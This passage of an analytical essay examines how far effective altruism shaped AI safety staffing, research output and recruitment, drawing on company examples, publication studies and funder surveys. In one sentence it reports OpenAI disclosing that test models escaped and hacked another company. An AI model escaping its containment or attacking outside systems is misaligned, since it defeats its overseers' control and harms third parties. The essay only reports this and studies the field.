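In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT and had given it misleading information about safety. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of Altman might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Leike's move fits this, but Lazzaro was describing the mood among researchers and gave no hiring figures. In the discussion of Koehler's memo, a commenter called titotal pointed out that Altman has since publicly split with effective altruism.

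OpenAI says its safety teams are large and growing. In 2026 it had a head of safety, Saachi Jain, and at least one researcher with the job title "Misalignment Preparedness". David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, is the clearest example of a senior safety employee with no known tie to effective altruism. In three and a half years he oversaw reports on 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough.

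Mowshowitz notes that Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk. Joshua Achiam, a colleague at OpenAI, vouched that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk and "wasn't to my knowledge an EA". Achiam evidently thought this would make people take the criticism more seriously. If others at OpenAI share that attitude, effective altruists there have a reason to keep quiet about their views.

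Robinson could not recall any colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. Companies can hire many people from outside effective altruism and still draw on a narrow range of backgrounds. Robinson wanted companies to learn from fields that have spent decades preventing accidents. A machine learning degree or an effective altruism fellowship is unlikely to teach those lessons.

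### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's ties to effective altruism are harder to trace. DeepMind began in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor. Some DeepMind staff attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, so people at the company were discussing the dangers of AI when the field of AI safety was still very small. That early interest came through DeepMind's own researchers and its contacts with people worried about AI, only some of whom were effective altruists.

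Anca Dragan, a computer scientist, is the vice president for AI safety and alignment. Two other senior safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, are on Caleb Parikh's list of 13 people he considered at least EA-adjacent. Parikh judged people by their values, not by what they call themselves, so his list suggests some overlap with the movement's ideas but doesn't show what share of the team belongs to it.

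The team's size is also uncertain. McAleese's figure of 30 full-time equivalents and a reader's estimate of more than 40 cover technical safety work, while a company spokeswoman described an "extensive team" across the organisation. Google DeepMind's leaders seem to have said less in public about effective altruism than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called for an international body to set standards for new models, which someone could support out of ordinary concern for public safety.

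### High pay and mixed motives

People once had to accept low pay and little recognition to work on AI safety. MacAskill estimates that some employers now offer new staff around $1 million a year. In early 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, months before it became a public company worth about $1 trillion. Someone who cares only about money, interesting problems or working with famous researchers now has good reasons to apply.

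The companies also pay for training. When Anthropic introduced its fellowship for AI safety research, it planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months and match them with mentors. By 2026 fellows received $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, and did not need a doctorate or previous machine learning experience. More than 40% of the first group later joined Anthropic full-time. Anthropic expected successful applicants to show enthusiasm for reducing catastrophic risks, but people can have that enthusiasm without being effective altruists, or learn to express it because they want the job.

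Higher pay can bring in more people who care about the risks while making them a smaller share of the applicants. Suppose a modestly paid team attracts 20 good applicants, 16 of whom care mainly about preventing harm. If it raises its pay and attracts 200, including 40 with the same motive, the number of such people more than doubles, but their share falls from 80% to 20%. Interviewers will also find it harder to identify them, since everyone now has a reason to sound concerned. One reader of Koehler's memo noted that people's altruism can become harder to judge from their AI work alone.

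Pay attracts effective altruists too. West was often annoyed when they chose the status, pay and comfort of leading companies over projects he thought would do more good. Some may want a high salary so they can give it away. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated that these pledges were worth about $37.8 billion in total when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Someone's pay therefore doesn't show whether their motives are altruistic.

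### "A talent program for Anthropic"

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Koehler that "EA AI Safety is a talent program for Anthropic", and blamed 80,000 Hours for encouraging people to seek powerful jobs in or around AI companies. In her view, young effective altruists fear looking unsophisticated, so they support whatever the current plan is and avoid public campaigning. She wanted the movement to return to scrappy, neglected work before it tried to grow. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, so Elmore would object to much of what Anthropic does even if it hired no effective altruists.

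The career moves and the recruiters at the San Francisco conference partly support her argument. Another critic complained that the 80,000 Hours job board listed roles at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, even though some were in policy or engineering support. A reader might have taken such a job believing it would reduce the risks, and ended up helping a company compete.

West replied that effective altruists were overrepresented among people doing unglamorous work, and gave his estimates as evidence. Elmore accepted that plenty of useful technical work existed outside the companies, but said that people trained in safety tended to end up at the companies anyway. Both claims can be true. If 100 effective altruists entered the field, 60 might join AI companies with 2,000 safety staff in total, and 40 might join small projects with 50 staff in total. Most would have gone to the companies,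 as Elmore fears, but they would make up 3% of the safety staff there and 80% of the staff on the small projects. Judging her charge requires data on where graduates of the movement's programmes go, and West's figures cover only who works in certain places.

The claim that the movement always supports Anthropic is less convincing. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, the organisation Elmore had blamed, but in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* he criticised Anthropic for quietly promoting a draft federal law that he thought would make dangerous AI training too hard to stop. Under the draft, the commerce secretary would have to prove to a single federal court in Washington that a risk was imminent, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin wanted company staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak in public.

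Wiblin also argues for working at these companies, because they are afraid of losing talented staff who decide their employer is in the wrong, and this gives employees some power over them. But employees can use this power only if they are willing to leave, and valuable shares and close friendships make leaving harder. The movement's charities may also find it harder to criticise Anthropic, because many of them could receive donations from its staff. Public criticism by one podcast host shows that dissent is possible, but it doesn't show how often people inside Anthropic act on it.

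### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for help to control the pace of AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. SmarterX later reported more than 1,300 signatories from nearly a dozen companies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* lists Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories' employers.

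The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that automated AI research might move too fast for people to understand or control the results. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Gold (2026) noted in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had escaped and hacked another company. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

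Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
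| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The Google row is the least reliable because the letter describes some signatories only as working for Google, which has far more than 10,219 employees. The other denominators are also rough.

Even so, many of the signatures must have come from outside the safety teams. Even if all 119 safety staff whom Glass.ai counted at Anthropic signed, they would account for only 22% of the company's signatures. At least 427 would have come from other staff, or from safety staff whom Glass.ai had missed or Anthropic had hired since. The signatories who said publicly that AI might advance too fast included people whose main job is to make it more capable, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

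A signature shows less about why someone was concerned. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race", while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and technology that serves the public interest. The letter also did not explicitly mention extinction, which made it easier to sign for people who consider extinction unlikely.

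The letter was not a poll either. About 96% of the employees in Trask's count had not signed, and they may have disagreed, worried about their careers or simply not heard of the letter in time. Amodei signed it, which probably made it easier for his employees to sign. Anthropic's higher rate could be due to this, its reputation for caution or its ties to effective altruism, and the totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

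The letter lists each signatory's name and employer, and often a job title, but not their ties to any movement. At least two signatories, Clark and Mann, have documented links to effective altruism. A researcher could look for others by comparing the names with public giving pledges and forum profiles, but would miss anyone who had kept their involvement private. Asking the signatories when they first became concerned about AI, and what persuaded them, would reveal much more about the movement's influence.

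## What publication data show about academic AI safety

AI companies reveal little about their staff, but academic papers list their authors, institutions and publication dates. Researchers have used these records to estimate how large the AI safety field is, where people do the work and who works with whom. The records don't show which authors are effective altruists, so these studies can't measure the movement's share of the field. They can show how much of the field lies outside the organisations that effective altruists know best, and how long people have worked on its problems.

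### How researchers measure a field from its papers

Researchers usually begin by searching a database for terms such as "alignment" or "robust". These searches also return a lot of irrelevant work, because "alignment" can mean matching up two images as well as giving an AI system the right values, as Silva points out in *Whose Safety?* (2026). Researchers can read a few thousand abstracts to decide which papers belong to the field, but for larger collections they train a classifier or use a language model. To map collaboration, they draw each author as a point and link any two who have written a paper together. If the field contains separate communities, most of the links will be within them.

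Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, looked for papers going back to 1985 and defined the field broadly, to include fairness, privacy and ethics as well as value alignment. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results were relevant, but this did not show how many relevant papers they had missed. They left out one subject, verifiability, because no search for it worked well. The techniques they found most often included decision trees and fuzzy systems, which have little to do with fears about superintelligence.

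The definition of the field can matter even more than the search terms. In this invented example, every paper deals with one of three subjects:

| Subject | Papers in 2010 | Papers in 2025 | 2025 papers by people who came through effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping highly capable AI under control | 2 | 90 | 45 |
| Making image classifiers resist noise and attacks | 60 | 300 | 10 |
| Preventing discrimination by automated decisions | 8 | 210 | 5 |
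| All three | 70 | 600 | 60 |

The same publication data support two different accounts of AI safety, depending on how the field is defined. If it covers only the control of highly capable AI, it produced 90 papers in 2025, half of them by people who came through effective altruism, and has grown 45-fold from almost nothing. If it includes all three subjects, it produced 600 papers, only 10% of them by such people, and has grown less than ninefold. Engineers were already working on most of this larger field when effective altruism had barely begun.

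### A broad count and a narrow one

The broadest recent count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO uses "a very broad definition" of AI safety and trained a machine learning model to find articles that fit. The newest figures are on the *AI safety* page of ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, and cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The last column covers only the most-cited 10% of articles in each year.

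| Country | Articles | Growth over the period | Share of all articles | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |

ETO counts an article with authors in two countries once for each country, according to its *Documentation*. It leaves out articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract, so the table understates China's output.

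Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Berkeley come next. The ten companies with the most articles include the German engineering company Robert Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO can count only published research, and companies may leave much of theirs unpublished.

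The American share implies a total of about 56,000 articles. If the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 headcount had written them all, each would have had to write more than eight a year, and more still if they co-wrote any. Most of the authors must therefore be people he did not count. Some may have ties to effective altruism, but most work on AI safety in this broad sense clearly happens outside the organisations on his lists.

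ETO's figures are less useful for tracking trends across editions. An earlier edition found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 30% had American authors. That is about 13,500 articles, more than the newest edition counts for the United States over a later period of the same length, even though the field was growing. ETO's data or methods must have changed, so the drop in the American share from 30% to 21% may not be real.

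Silva and Serena Oduro counted a much narrower field. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, drawn from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when there were 1,213 ethics papers.

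Much of the increase came after 2023, when there were 160 safety papers. The number grew eightfold in two years, while McAleese's headcounts imply that the number of people less than doubled over a similar period. Paper counts can grow faster than headcounts, but a gap this large suggests that many machine learning researchers took up safety without joining the organisations he listed.

Part of the increase may come from how papers were classified. Silva counts research on attacks against large language models as safety, but puts research on attacks against specialised image classifiers under reliability. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would enter the safety count even if her motives had not changed. The language models used to classify the papers also made mistakes. When Silva used a different model to check whether safety was central enough to each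 paper, the two models agreed only moderately after allowing for chance. These errors make the yearly totals approximate, but they are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold rise in safety's share.

Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for 72% of the safety papers. So most safety papers at the big conferences are on subjects that could interest a researcher who has never worried about extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects closest to the catastrophes that effective altruists fear. Silva left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where more of this work may appear.

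### How far apart safety and ethics researchers work

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and automated decisions that nobody is accountable for. If safety and ethics researchers rarely collaborate, effective altruists are more likely to overlook ethicists' existing work on problems that seem neglected.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the search found 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers but also returned many irrelevant ones, so they used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442. A paper counted as safety if it matched only safety terms, as ethics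 if it matched only ethics terms, and as mixed if it matched both. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by adding up the scores of their papers, then mapped the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, either safety or ethics. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about half of all collaborations would have been within one field, so safety and ethics researchers tend to work separately.

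However, the 83.1% appears to leave out everyone with a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stayed within their own field. At those rates, for every 100 links between the fields, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Links within a field would then make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, without counting any links to mixed authors. Yet mixed authors made up 51% of the people on the map. Some may only have used vocabulary from both fields, but others probably did work on both. The headline figure therefore describes the half of the authors who kept to one field, and makes the whole group look more divided than it is.

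Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship links separate one author from another. Five links or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, which again suggests a divide. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were this closely connected, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, so some of the distance between the two fields may come from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups.

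The study also warns that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When the field labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. A few prolific authors connect this network wherever the line between the fields is drawn, so their importance is weak evidence of a problem specific to safety and ethics.

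AI ethics and safety researchers might still use each other's ideas without writing together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for this in 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. They took the ethics papers from that field's two main conferences and the safety papers from an earlier collection, which they expanded with papers from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how seriously each paper discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both, and they checked some of the scores themselves.

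Of the AI ethics and AI safety papers, 95.4% were classed as disengaged from the other field. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field. Of the remaining engaged papers, 72 discussed both sets of concerns without examining the tensions between them, 59 tried to connect the fields, and 32 rejected the other field's approach.

Researchers can ignore the other field without being hostile to it. Someone improving a robot's response to noisy data, for example, may have no reason to discuss discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several problems that both fields study, including opaque models, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. Both fields also study how to build human values into AI systems, though papers that seriously discuss the other field disagree about whether people's conflicting values can be combined into one target.

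Silva is more concerned about whose suffering counts as a safety problem. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva classified most research on social bias as ethics. To get around this, Silva also looked at how 254 papers on race described the harm, whatever their field, and found that only three used the language of safety.

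These findings support Silva's view that safety research pays little attention to racial harm. Silva also connects this neglect to eugenics, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres consider an intellectual ancestor of effective altruism and several related movements. Abstracts are not enough to test that explanation, because the same pattern could arise if researchers who care equally about both kinds of harm divided the work between conferences.

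### Whether the field began with effective altruism

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and write that effective altruism "heavily influenced" its course. They offer this history as background, and their map of collaborations doesn't test it. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) instead describe AI safety as a continuation of the safety work engineers have long done on aircraft, medicines and computer systems.

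They searched two databases on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 that cited a clear need for safe AI as a motivation and had lessons beyond a single application.

The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled examples that cause a classifier to make errors. Other groups dealt with deliberate attacks, systems that nobody can monitor properly, and machines that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, including machines that resist correction, and it contained the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that a focus on existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety for other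 reasons.

Their search method made this result more likely. Searching for "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data, because statisticians and engineers use the word for methods that cope with it. They also left out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about existential risk often publish. (Ahmed and colleagues did observe online forums for their ethnography, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026).) The review shows that a lot of peer-reviewed safety research is done for ordinary reasons, but it can't show what proportion of all safety research is.

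A resemblance between two fields doesn't show that one grew out of the other, either. Aircraft engineers and AI researchers could have learned to value reliability independently. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes three neighbouring fields that "lack a common origin". It traces AI safety to fears that AI would escape human control, and research on fairness to concern about biased data. By the same account, the methods of aerospace engineering passed mainly to the third field, which studies how people and autonomous machines work together, rather than to AI safety.

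Critics can therefore object that AI safety has effective altruist origins only if the term means work on existential risk. They are right about the broad field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh traced citations from 11 papers, one of which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, years before effective altruism existed. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a way for a machine to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. The papers that Juric and colleagues analysed go back even further.

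McAleese, Koehler and MacAskill were discussing a narrower field. McAleese counted people trying to reduce existential risk, and Koehler and MacAskill were writing about AGI. None of them claims that effective altruists invented robust classifiers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower usage the "Catastrophic Conception" of AI safety and reject it, because they think the best definition draws no sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. Even if they are right about the definition, we can still ask who started the work on catastrophic risk.

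The reply is sound, but the narrow field didn't begin with effective altruism either. Bostrom was writing about existential risk in 2002, and Yudkowsky's institute had turned to the dangers of AI before effective altruists took up the subject. Effective altruists then built up the young field, mainly by bringing it recruits, money and a way of choosing priorities.

Anyone who makes this reply must also use the narrow definition when measuring growth. Comparing the small group worried about existential risk in 2015 with ETO's 56,000 articles would not show that the field had outgrown the movement, because most of those articles may belong to research traditions the movement never led. Silva's count is a fairer basis for comparison, and it suggests that even a fairly narrow field has grown quickly in academic machine learning, though mainly in subjects that people can study without being worried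 about extinction.

A paper's subject often can't show why it was written. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Roytburg and Miller consider the paper that turned philosophical worries into a technical programme. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used it as another starting point for the citation search in their 2025 review. Two of the paper's problems are how a machine can explore safely and how it should handle unfamiliar situations. Both matter to people who fear superintelligence and to people who want a warehouse robot to stop hitting shelves.

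### University groups and their funding

An academic can build a career independently of effective altruism and still receive some funding from it. Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning for 16 years when a grant from Open Philanthropy helped launch his Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Without the grant, the centre might have opened later or employed fewer people. Not everyone there studied catastrophic risk. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, for example, was a member when he and his colleagues compared AI safety with research on fairness and human control of machines.

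Open Philanthropy also gave large sums to the Georgetown centre behind ETO, which counts the field's papers. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which has no roots in effective altruism, supported some of the work of classifying them. There is no obvious sign that Open Philanthropy's money shaped the count. ETO defined AI safety very broadly, whereas many effective altruists would probably have defined it narrowly, around catastrophic risk.

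Other academics have found money elsewhere. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, wrote the 2025 review with Bálint Gyevnár, a computer scientist then at the University of Edinburgh. Schmidt Sciences was the main funder. A doctoral training centre funded by the British government's research agency and the university supported Gyevnár's share of the work, and the agency's Arts and Humanities Research Council also contributed. Academics who don't need money from the movement's funders can still have ties to the companies whose products they study. By 2026 Kasirzadeh listed Google DeepMind as well as Carnegie Mellon as an affiliation.

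These cases show that different arrangements are possible, but not how common each one is. A researcher could learn more by checking which funders acknowledged in Silva's 2,182 safety papers have roots in effective altruism. This would miss some support, because a paper may list the agency that paid for one experiment but not the donor who helped set up the centre years earlier.

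## Surveys of how people entered the field

Several organisations have asked people what drew them to AI safety, which publication records don't show. The two most detailed surveys come from Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether its grants for recruiting and training were working. Most of the people it asked already had some contact with its network, so the surveys are better evidence about that network than about the whole field.

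### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who did, or might do, work that its longtermist staff considered a priority. Many worked on AI, but others worked on biological risks or on building up effective altruism. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* (2021) explains that staff mostly invited people they or their advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers.

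Invitees also had to know effective altruist ideas fairly well, or be close to someone in the community, so that detailed questions about it wouldn't seem strange. Open Philanthropy would therefore rarely have invited a machine learning researcher with no contact with the movement, however much she had done for AI safety. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, which is an excellent response rate for a survey that probably took about three hours, but it doesn't correct for how the invitees were selected.

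The survey first asked people what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with others of similar ability and background. They could mention anything since their early teens, and then chose the four most important factors. Later, they saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them.

Respondents gave 867 answers to the open question. Between 45% and 50% clearly involved "EA/EA-adjacent" ideas or communities, while others mentioned factors such as supportive families and an altruistic temperament. The "EA/EA-adjacent" category also covered work on global catastrophic risks and parts of rationalist thought, so fewer than half of the answers concerned effective altruism itself.

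Among answers that named a particular organisation, person, piece of writing or group, Rose gives roughly 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to people respondents had dealt with directly, 15% to writing and 10% to groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit given to all effective altruism groups. Early recruitment seems to have depended heavily on a few campuses and on conversations with particular people.

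The answers depended on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second among the 34 influences when respondents rated a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they answered in their own words. Respondents knew who was asking, and the survey was not anonymous. Some may also have been crediting Open Philanthropy for programmes it funded. Rose's team advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own high ranking.

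The survey is also old. Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and half of the respondents who gave the age at which they first encountered these ideas had done so by about 2015.

### The survey of 2023

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) reports answers from 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies, at research and policy organisations and at groups that recruit and train others, as well as promising people early in their careers. The survey again asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. The table gives some of the answers.

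| Influence named in the top four | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx, the movement's conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| An online course on AGI safety | 5 | 2% |

Each respondent could name up to four influences, so adding the percentages could count some people more than once. Someone who named a university group, 80,000 Hours and a conference, for example, would appear in all three of the top rows. Those rows contain 186 mentions, which came from between 82 and 186 people, or 25% to 57% of respondents. The number would be 82 if everyone who named 80,000 Hours or a conference also named a university group, and 186 if nobody named more than one of the three.

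In the one figure Bergal gives that counts each person once, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. This does not measure the share who came through effective altruism, because some of the funded programmes teach AI safety without the movement's philosophy, and a person who credited only Peter Singer's books would not count towards the 60%. The row for university groups is ambiguous in the same way, since some groups were about effective altruism and others about AI safety.

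Bergal herself lists several weaknesses in the survey. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit and train people for the field. Respondents also knew that the funder was asking, which may have made them think of its grantees. The answers mainly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was still new, so its 2% is a poor measure of its importance today.

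Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, doesn't appear to have published a later survey of this kind. Bergal's impression is that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often discover the field directly. She works for a funder that supports both routes, so she is well placed to notice this change, but she gives no figures for it.

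### Why 60% of respondents isn't 60% of the field

Suppose we want the share of everyone in AI safety who would name a programme the funder supported. Let *s* be the part of the field that resembles Bergal's respondents, and *r* the rate at which everyone else would name such a programme. Then:

overall share = 0.6*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)

If 30% of the field resembles the respondents and 10% of the others would name a funded programme, the overall share is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25, or 25%. Nobody has measured *s* or *r*, so we should check how much the result depends on them.

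| Part of the field that resembles the respondents | If none of the others would name a funded programme | If 10% would | If 30% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 15% | 33% |
| 30% | 18% | 25% | 39% |
| 60% | 36% | 40% | 48% |

If we assume nothing about *r* and set *s* at 30%, the overall share could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. The upper end is implausible because people outside the funder's network would have to name its programmes more often than people inside it. The lower half of the range is more realistic, but it still extends from a minor influence to a very large one.

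McAleese's headcount can't fill the gap, because the survey's 329 respondents included people who worked on other risks or hadn't started work yet. People who never took the survey might also closely resemble those who did, and *s* depends on that resemblance. Measuring it would require a survey of people chosen without regard to whom the funder knows.

Growth in the field can also change the overall share. If the field doubled and all the newcomers came from outside the funder's network, *s* would fall from 30% to 15%. With *r* still at 10%, the overall share would fall from 25% to about 18%.

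Results from other surveys also depend heavily on who responds. In 2022, 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users, and 61% said it had influenced their careers more than any other resource, while 7% named CEA. In Open Philanthropy's survey a year later, only 20% of respondents put 80,000 Hours in their top four. The questions differed, but 80,000 Hours was also surveying people who had already found it useful enough to stay in touch.

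In the 2024 EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities ran among people in the movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers excluded everyone who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours was still the most common answer, so the finding is fairly robust, but one source of respondents had raised the figure by six percentage points. Open Philanthropy has published no comparable check for its 60% figure.

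The funder also has a stake in the result. It ran the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants, and Bergal uses the findings to persuade people to take up the kind of work her team funds. She says her team tries to correct for some of the biases when it uses the data. Her openness about the biases makes the surveys more useful, but outsiders can't check the corrections.

### Whether people would have come anyway

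Even a representative survey of influences would not measure counterfactual influence, because people can usually say what they remember as important but have to guess what they would have done without it.

Alongside the survey, Bergal asked nine people doing work she considered valuable how they had come to it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore AI safety without first being certain about it, and he later spent a year on internships in the field. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought friends in Oxford had made her take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Marius Hobbhahn said his organisation, Apollo Research, would definitely not exist without MATS, where he developed his research plans and found people for its founding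 team.

Julian Hazell, another grantmaker Bergal quotes, said a career grant and a governance fellowship sped up his career, but he thought he would probably have reached AI governance anyway. He might well name both among his top influences in a survey. Treating each mention as a career that would not otherwise have happened would overstate the effect of the grant and fellowship.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 60 of 100 people in a field name a training programme when asked how they entered. Without it, 15 of the 60 would never have entered, 30 would have entered a year later and 15 would have entered at the same time. Over ten years the 100 people do 1,000 years of work, of which the programme added 15 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 180. So 60% of people name the programme, but it accounts for 18% of the work. The calculation treats all years of work as equal, so it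 would undervalue a programme that led someone to found an important organisation.

Surveys of people in the field also miss those a programme put off. Rose warns that the 2020 data come mainly from success stories and contain little about people who started on this path and left, or who might have started under other conditions. If a university group drew in five students but put off two others who would have become good researchers, a survey might record praise from the five but would not reach the other two.

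Bergal's nine stories also help distinguish entering the field through effective altruism from entering through AI safety itself. Five mention effective altruist friends, groups or events as part of the person's path. The other four mostly describe books, workshops and contact with people already working on AI safety. Two of those four people joined or met the AI safety community at Harvard before working at Redwood Research. But the routes overlap even among these four. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, was given a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, when he started at Harvard. Hobbhahn had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which began at CEA. Bergal chose the stories to illustrate her argument, so they don't show what share of the whole field came through effective altruism.

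### How far the two groups overlap

In 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) compares the two groups' backgrounds, personalities and opinions. If most alignment researchers were effective altruists, the two surveys would largely describe the same people.

Men outnumbered women about nine to one among the alignment researchers and two to one among the effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. About 55% of the alignment researchers described themselves as politically progressive to some extent, compared with 80% of the effective altruists. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion as a moral value, and the alignment researchers scored higher on liberty.

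These differences suggest that alignment researchers are not typical of the effective altruism movement, but they don't show how many of the researchers are effective altruists. AE Studio intended its effective altruism survey for people who did not work on technical alignment, so someone who belonged to both groups would normally answer only the survey for researchers. As a result, the two samples overlap less than the communities do. AE Studio also recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong and the effective altruism forum, so it would have missed many researchers with no ties to either community.

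The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than reducing risks from AI, though they expected others in the movement to put AI first. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists were generally lukewarm about longtermism, even those actively involved in the movement.

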